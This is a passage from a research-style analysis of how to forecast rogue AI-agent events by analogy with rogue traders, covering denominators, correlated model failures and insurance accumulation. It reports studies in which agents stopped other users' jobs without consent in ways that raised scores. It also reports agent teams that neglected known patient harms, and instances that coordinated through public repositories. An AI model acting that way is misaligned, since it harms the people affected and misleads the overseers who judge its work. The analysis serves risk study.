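Treating the runs as independent doubles the estimated rate and makes it look far more certain than it is, because the upper limit is then only six times the lower one, compared with 30 times when the four runs are grouped together. The last row treats the four runs as perfectly dependent. If Mustahsan and colleagues' correlations for task success also apply to misconduct, the four runs provide as much information as 1.2 to 2.1 independent runs, and all six provide as much as about 2.4 to 3.8, so the interval should be narrower than the last row shows.

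The denominator has the same problem. If the 141,006 runs were repeats of 1,000 tests, they contain less evidence than 141,006 different tests would. It would also help to know how often Opus 4.7 attempted the test that led to the four attacks. Four attacks in four attempts would suggest that the test almost guaranteed the behaviour, while four in 400 would suggest that chance played a much larger part.

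### How insurers treat simultaneous losses

Clustered losses increase the money an insurer must hold, which depends on its worst years, but not the fair premium, which depends on the average loss. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $1 million to a rogue agent. The expected yearly loss is $1,000 per company whether or not the agents fail together. If they fail independently, $5 million would cover the losses in more than 999 years out of 1,000. If they all depend on one model and fail together, the insurer would owe $1 billion in one year out of 1,000.

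Insurers call this build-up of linked losses accumulation. Zhu warns that when many customers rely on the same model or vendor, a risk that looks local can become a correlated exposure across an insurer's portfolio, and recommends that insurers map these dependencies and set an aggregate limit, which caps the total they will pay for AI losses under a policy. Insurers can also pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. In a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of premiums and losses, while aggregate reinsurance pays once the insurer's total losses pass a threshold.

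Whether a shared failure counts as one event or many can determine who pays for it. Under a reinsurance contract that covers all losses above $10 million per event, the reinsurer would pay $990 million if the 1,000 losses of $1 million each in the example counted as one event, but nothing if they counted as separate events. The wording on shared causes therefore matters as much in an AI policy as the choice between runs and incidents does in a failure rate.

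Trout and colleagues also worry about reliance on a few model providers and recommend that insurers build catastrophe models, which simulate rare events that hit many policyholders. For the most extreme AI risks, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs, and government backstops. Spreading customers across providers does not fully remove the risk of linked losses. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports a warning from research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that such losses can spread even where providers differ. The small gap Kohli found between same-family and cross-family correlations supports this.

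### When agents work together

Dependence alone leaves the average number of events unchanged. Interaction can change the average too, because an agent may behave differently in a group than alone. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that agents conform when they communicate, and treats their correlation as varying with team size.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program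 caught.

Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent, which means it missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

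Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Programmers kept to their own part of the code. Teams tested the whole program on real data less often than single agents did, and when they found that it would harm patients, they tried to fix it less often. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted repairs. The explanation fit the recommender results less well.

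Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer with authority to change any file. It brought sepsis teams back to the range of single agents, and recommender teams close to that range for every model except Opus 4.6.

These tests measured choices between conflicting goals rather than rule-breaking, and only in Claude models. They are still evidence against multiplying a single agent's failure rate by the size of its team. No general adjustment factor can correct the result, because the same model had a gap of 59 points in one task and 3 in the other.

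Agents can also belong to different people and compete for the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes. In each setting, it compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team that gave each user a separate agent. The teams did worse in all four. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator.

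Larger teams were also less active. As teams sharing the budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, so the number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. An estimate in agent-years would quadruple even though fewer agents were acting.

Other risks exist only when there are several agents. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. The number of ways one agent can interfere with another rises from 12 in a team of four to 240 in a team of sixteen, because each agent has fifteen others to interfere with instead of three. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so a company that watched only the group's output could mistake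 the interference for good work.

Paliskara and colleagues measured performance, not harm in real use, and their result depends on the instructions the team receives. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The best exposure unit for agents that work together is therefore the whole team, using a failure rate that the company measures on the team it plans to use.

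Human traders also act in groups. In 2004 National Australia Bank revealed that four currency options traders had together hidden losses of A$360 million. This is one event in a count of losses but four in a count of rogue traders. People who collude usually have to communicate, and their colleagues may report them. A junior colleague helped to expose the Australian scheme, and chat-room transcripts became evidence against traders at rival banks who rigged currency benchmarks. Copies of a model can act alike without communicating, so a search of their logs for a conspiracy may find nothing. They may also communicate where nobody expects it. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four incidents, but according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, instances in separate test runs elsewhere have coordinated through public code repositories.

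## One estimate worked under every denominator

Whether copies of a model fail together affects how rogue events cluster, but the expected number of events depends heavily on the denominator. To show this, we apply one human rate in five ways to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents that run all year. The twelve banks had billion-dollar events at a rate of 1.8 per million staff-years, and the example treats every employee in that count as a trader.

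| | One trader | One agent | Agent ÷ trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in a year | 2,000 | 8,760 | 4.38 |
| Decisions per hour | 12.5 | 1,250 | 100 |
| Authorised limit | $50 million | $1 million | 0.02 |
| Share of time without review | 90% | 27% | 0.3 |

The 27% comes from Anthropic's February study, where it was the share of tool calls with no apparent human involvement. Applying it to running time is an extra assumption, and the 90% for traders is a guess.

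### Five forecasts from one human rate

With working hours as the denominator, 1.8 events per million trader-years becomes 0.9 per billion hours, because a million trader-years contain 2 billion working hours. The fleet runs for 8.76 million hours a year, or 0.00876 billion, so the expected number of events is 0.9 × 0.00876, or about 0.0079 a year.

| Denominator | Human rate | Fleet's exposure in a year | Expected events a year | One event every |
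|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, with one agent counted as one trader | 1.8 per million trader-years | 1,000 agent-years | 0.0018 | 560 years |
| Hours | 0.9 per billion hours | 8.76 million hours | 0.0079 | 130 years |
| Decisions | 0.072 per billion decisions | 10.95 billion decisions | 0.79 | 15 months |
| Delegated capital | 0.036 per $1 trillion held for a year | $1 billion | 0.000036 | 28,000 years |
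| Unreviewed hours | 1 per billion unreviewed hours | 2.37 million unreviewed hours | 0.0024 | 420 years |

The highest of the five forecasts is about 22,000 times the lowest. All five use the same two rogue traders, the same fleet, and adjustment factors of 1.

### Why finding more rogue traders would not help

The number of human events cancels when we divide one forecast by another, as it did in the earlier comparison of years with decisions. For any two denominators:

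forecast A ÷ forecast B = (AI exposure ÷ human exposure, in unit A) ÷ (AI exposure ÷ human exposure, in unit B)

One agent has 438 times a trader's exposure in decisions (4.38 × 100) and 0.02 times a trader's exposure in capital. The risk estimate based on decisions is therefore 21,900 times the estimate based on capital (438 ÷ 0.02), whatever the number of rogue traders.

The 95% Poisson interval for the human rate runs from 0.2 to 6.6 events per million staff-years. That is a factor of about 30, which is small next to the 21,900-fold gap between the forecasts. If researchers had 200 rogue traders to count instead of two, the interval would shrink to a factor of about 1.3, but the gap would stay the same. Counting only traders in the human exposure would raise the rate to 5.4 per million and triple all five forecasts, which would also leave the gap unchanged.

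The forecasts by years, hours and unreviewed hours overlap once we include the Poisson interval, but this doesn't mean they might agree. All three use the same unknown human rate, so the forecast by hours is 4.38 times the forecast by years even if the true rate is far from 1.8.

The gap between forecasts depends on the fleet. If each agent made decisions at a trader's pace and had a $50 million limit, the highest forecast would be only 4.38 times the lowest. The choice of denominator therefore matters least for agents that work much like traders.

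### Why the capital forecast fails

The 0.000036 is a forecast of billion-dollar losses, because the human count includes only those. An agent with a $1 million limit cannot lose $1 billion unless it exceeds its authority a thousandfold. The whole fleet could lose that much within its limits only if every agent lost its full limit. If each agent's money sits in a separate prepaid account without credit, the correct forecast for an agent acting alone is zero. If an agent can get around its limit, the limit no longer measures its exposure, and the risk could be far higher than 0.000036. The forecast also assumes that events grow in proportion to each agent's limit. If they grew only with the square root of the limit (*β* of 0.5), the forecast would rise to about 0.00025.

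The human cases also involved broken limits. A trader with a $50 million limit who loses $1 billion has lost 20 times the limit. The equivalent loss for one of these agents, with a $1 million limit, is $20 million, which would not appear in a count of billion-dollar events.

The remedy is to use capital for severity and something else for frequency. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, separate the two in a formula for insuring an agent's work:

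expected claim = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × average of min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)

Here *p* is the probability of a claim, *v* is a discount for how clearly the agent's actions caused the loss, and *ρ* is the share the customer bears (not the correlation of the previous section). *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible, and *C* is the most the insurer will pay. In their method, the value of the exposed assets affects *S* but not *p*, so a richer customer has larger losses but not more frequent ones.

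A company estimating its own expected loss, rather than the insurer's, can replace *C* with the agent's limit only if something outside the agent enforces that limit. The table shows how much this matters for the invented fleet.

| What happens to the $1 million limit | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss, frequency by hours | Expected yearly loss, frequency by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds, and the agent loses everything | $1 million | $7,900 | $790,000 |
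| It fails, and the loss is 39 times the limit, as in Kerviel's case | $39 million | $310,000 | $31 million |
| It fails, and the loss is as large as at a bank | $1 billion | $7.9 million | $790 million |

The expected loss in the last row is 1,000 times that in the first, ten times the effect of switching from hours to decisions. A company can also test whether a limit holds, for example by trying to exceed it from the agent's own account.

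The estimates in the first two rows are probably too low because the human rate includes only schemes that grew past $1 billion. It leaves out every trader a bank caught after a loss of $1 million or $39 million. Lowering the threshold to $100 million raised the rate to at least 2.8 per million, and nobody appears to have published a count for the same banks at $1 million.

### Report every row or choose one

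Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement that a single event belongs to many classes, which give it different probabilities. The invented fleet can likewise be counted as 1,000 workers, 8.76 million hours of work or $1 billion of authority. The paper argues that the reference class problem is not actually a problem. It also cites Hájek's 2007 suggestion that a frequentist could state a conditional probability, such as the chance that John Smith lives to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption.

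Each row of the forecast table assumes that risk is proportional to that row's denominator. The fleet's expected number of events is 0.79 a year if risk is proportional to decisions, and 0.0024 if it is proportional to unreviewed hours. Reporting all five rows with their assumptions is honest and lets readers substitute their own figures. However, a company deciding whether to deploy the fleet also needs to know which assumption is closest to the truth.

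Choosing a denominator requires an argument about how the harm comes about. A hidden loss that grows over weeks, as in the famous rogue trading cases, needs time during which nobody is likely to expose it, which favours unreviewed hours as the denominator. Decisions fit less well because most decisions in such a scheme are not new chances to go rogue, and capital belongs in the estimate of severity, not frequency. This leaves the forecasts based on years, hours and unreviewed hours, which range from 0.0018 to 0.0079 events a year, a factor of 4.4.

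Xu and colleagues give another reason to doubt the count of decisions. They score each run by how risky its actions are and found that the meaning of the score depends on the work. In coding, very risky actions often signal danger. In customer service, an agent may fail because company policy prevents it from acting, so a run with little action can be the bad one.

An analyst could still pick the mechanism that gives a convenient answer. Writing it down before computing any forecast makes this harder. A company can also test the choice on failures common enough to count, such as small payments outside an agent's instructions. It could run two groups of similar agents for the same number of hours, with one group working twice as fast. If the faster group makes twice as many unauthorised payments per hour, that supports counting decisions, at least for failures of that kind, while equal numbers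 per hour would support counting time.

Another approach is to use a much more specific unit. Xu and colleagues would price each episode, defined as one customer, one task and the recorded actions of one run, rather than the model or the agent. In their simulated portfolio, charging every customer of a product the same price made low-exposure customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. The paper's own rules generated the simulated losses, so the dollar figures illustrate the problem but do not measure it in a real market.

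Xu and colleagues also prove that finer pricing reduces error exactly when customers of the same product have different expected costs. However, the data required grows with the number of features that describe an episode. They conclude that an unrestricted general-purpose agent is not insurable, but an agent in a defined role, with fixed permissions and a history of comparable runs, can be. Two rogue traders are too few to estimate a rate for each type of episode, but the same reasoning suggests limiting the comparison to agents in a role like a trader's, for which the choice of denominator also matters less.

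### Averaging the rows

An analyst who can't choose a denominator could average the estimates from several. Freitas-Groff averaged across reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) for a much larger question, the chance that AI more capable than people causes human extinction. The classes included the fate of other species after a more intelligent one appeared, defects in consumer products, earlier inventions that had looked dangerous, and known threats such as asteroids.

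Freitas-Groff began with equal weights, cut the weight of estimates that largely repeated each other, and sometimes departed from equality where a class seemed especially relevant. The comparison with intelligent species received the most weight. One of the two averages was a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates instead of adding them. It converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and combines them using weights that sum to 1:

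average odds = odds₁^w₁ × odds₂^w₂ × … × oddsₙ^wₙ

The result is then converted back to a probability. A single estimate of zero would make the product zero, so Freitas-Groff first replaced any 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value (winsorising). For extinction within 50 years, the geometric mean was 0.032% and the arithmetic mean was 3.75%, about 116 times higher. Freitas-Groff reports both, describes the exercise as rough and does not recommend treating the figures as final.

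The invented fleet has the same problem. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the five forecasts is 0.16 events a year, and the geometric mean is 0.0039 (0.0043 if converted to odds first). The arithmetic mean is 41 times the geometric mean, a gap larger than the width of the Poisson interval.

A good argument for the arithmetic mean is that it equals the expected number of events, 0.16 a year, if exactly one of the five proportionality assumptions is true and each is equally likely. In that case, the geometric mean would understate the expected loss by a factor of 41. But the forecast by decisions supplies 98% of the arithmetic mean. Even with a weight of 1%, it would add 0.0079 events a year, as much as the whole forecast by hours. The average therefore depends mostly on how likely the analyst thinks it is that risk is proportional to the number of decisions.

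The geometric mean is less dominated by one high value than the arithmetic mean is, and it is better suited to combining the views of experts who have each weighed different evidence. But the five forecasts all rest on the same two cases and differ only in one assumption, so averaging them does not cancel out independent errors.

The geometric mean also depends on which rows the analyst includes. Adding a sixth row for unreviewed decisions, with a forecast of 0.24, would double it to 0.0078. If the limits are enforced and the capital forecast is zero, the geometric mean is also zero. Winsorising would replace that zero with 0.0018, the next lowest forecast, and raise the mean to 0.0086. Freitas-Groff's rule of giving overlapping estimates less weight would help with the sixth row, but deciding which rows overlap takes the same causal reasoning that averaging was supposed to avoid.

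Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the range is still informative, and that the exercise shows which class someone needs to reach a high or low figure. The last point is the most useful here, since anyone who expects this fleet to produce a billion-dollar loss within a few years has to believe that risk rises roughly in proportion to the number of decisions.

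Averaging denominators works better for trends. Besides their pricing formula, Trout and colleagues built an index of AI use from five series, including ChatGPT's weekly users, the amount of text that models processed and companies' spending on access to models. They divided each series by its starting value to remove the units, and gave company spending double weight. A similar index of incidents grew more slowly, so incidents per unit of use fell to about 20% of the 2023 level by 2025. When they left out one series at a time, that figure ranged from 11% to 31%.

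The incident index is weak evidence of actual harm because it mixes lawsuits and news reports with accounts that companies banned before any harm occurred. Trout and colleagues therefore claim only a direction, not an absolute rate. For the invented fleet, the same leave-one-out check shows that the average level depends heavily on which forecasts are included. The geometric mean falls from 0.0039 to 0.0010 without the forecast by decisions, and rises to 0.013 without the forecast by capital.

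### When to give no estimate

Mengesha and colleagues make abstention the last of four tiers of evidence, after direct measurement, a combination of indirect measures and a range from experts. Disagreement among the experts is a reason to abstain, as is exceeding the limit of two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) mentioned earlier. They call abstention a valid finding because it establishes that the evidence cannot support even a rough figure.

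Their rule concerns uncertainty about the size of one quantity. For the invented fleet, we know the exposure in every unit but are unsure which unit matters. Extending the rule to this case seems reasonable, since a decision-maker faces an equally wide range either way. With all five rows, the range spans 4.3 orders of magnitude, so the analyst should abstain.

Once the causal argument has ruled out decisions and capital as denominators, the three remaining forecasts differ by a factor of only 4.4. Adding the 95% Poisson interval widens the range to between 0.0002 and 0.029 events a year, a factor of about 130, which is just over the threshold. With a 90% interval, the factor would be about 78 and the rule would permit an estimate. Because the result depends on a conventional choice of interval, the rule should not settle the matter alone.

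The company's intended use of the estimate is a better guide. Suppose it will accept one billion-dollar event per decade, or 0.1 a year. The whole range for the three remaining rows is below that limit, so its width does not affect the decision. The forecast by decisions, 0.79, is far above the limit, so the company would be relying entirely on the argument for rejecting that row and should test it before deploying the fleet. If the company will accept only one event per century, or 0.01 a year, the three central forecasts are within that limit but the upper end of the range is not, and the company cannot determine from the human record whether the fleet is safe enough.

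Kumar and colleagues' registry includes records in which a generative AI system took the action. Among these, 54% of the records involving fully autonomous systems described actual harm, compared with 8% of those involving systems that needed approval. Kumar and colleagues abstain from attributing the difference to autonomy, partly because nearly all the records in the approval group were vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, which seldom involve actual harm.

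A company that abstains from making an estimate still has to set limits and buy insurance, and without a number it may fall back on intuition. It can still make comparisons that don't need the human rate. If it doubles the number of identical agents with the same workload, all five forecasts double. If it halves the share of time without review, the forecast based on unreviewed hours halves and the other four stay the same, so the benefit depends on whether risk is proportional to unreviewed hours.

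For the invented fleet, the most defensible course is to publish all five rows without averaging them and to use unreviewed hours for the main forecast of hidden losses that grow slowly. That forecast, 0.0024, should not be reported alone, because it relies on a guess that 90% of traders' time goes unreviewed. The forecast is inversely proportional to that share, so it would double if the share were only 45%.

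### A reporting checklist

An estimate based on rogue trading should state:

1. The event it forecasts, including the smallest loss that counts and whether undetected cases are included.
2. The number of human events, the human exposure, the period and the Poisson interval.
3. What counts as one agent, and the fleet's exposure in every unit considered.
4. The ratio of AI exposure to human exposure for each denominator, so that readers can recompute the forecasts.
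5. The mechanism behind the chosen denominator, and the reason for rejecting each of the others.
6. Frequency and severity separately, with evidence that any limit on losses holds without the agent's cooperation.
7. A range for each adjustment factor that passes the four tests, and confirmation that the denominator does not already contain it.
8. The spread between denominators, the weights behind any average, and the decision that the estimate is meant to inform.
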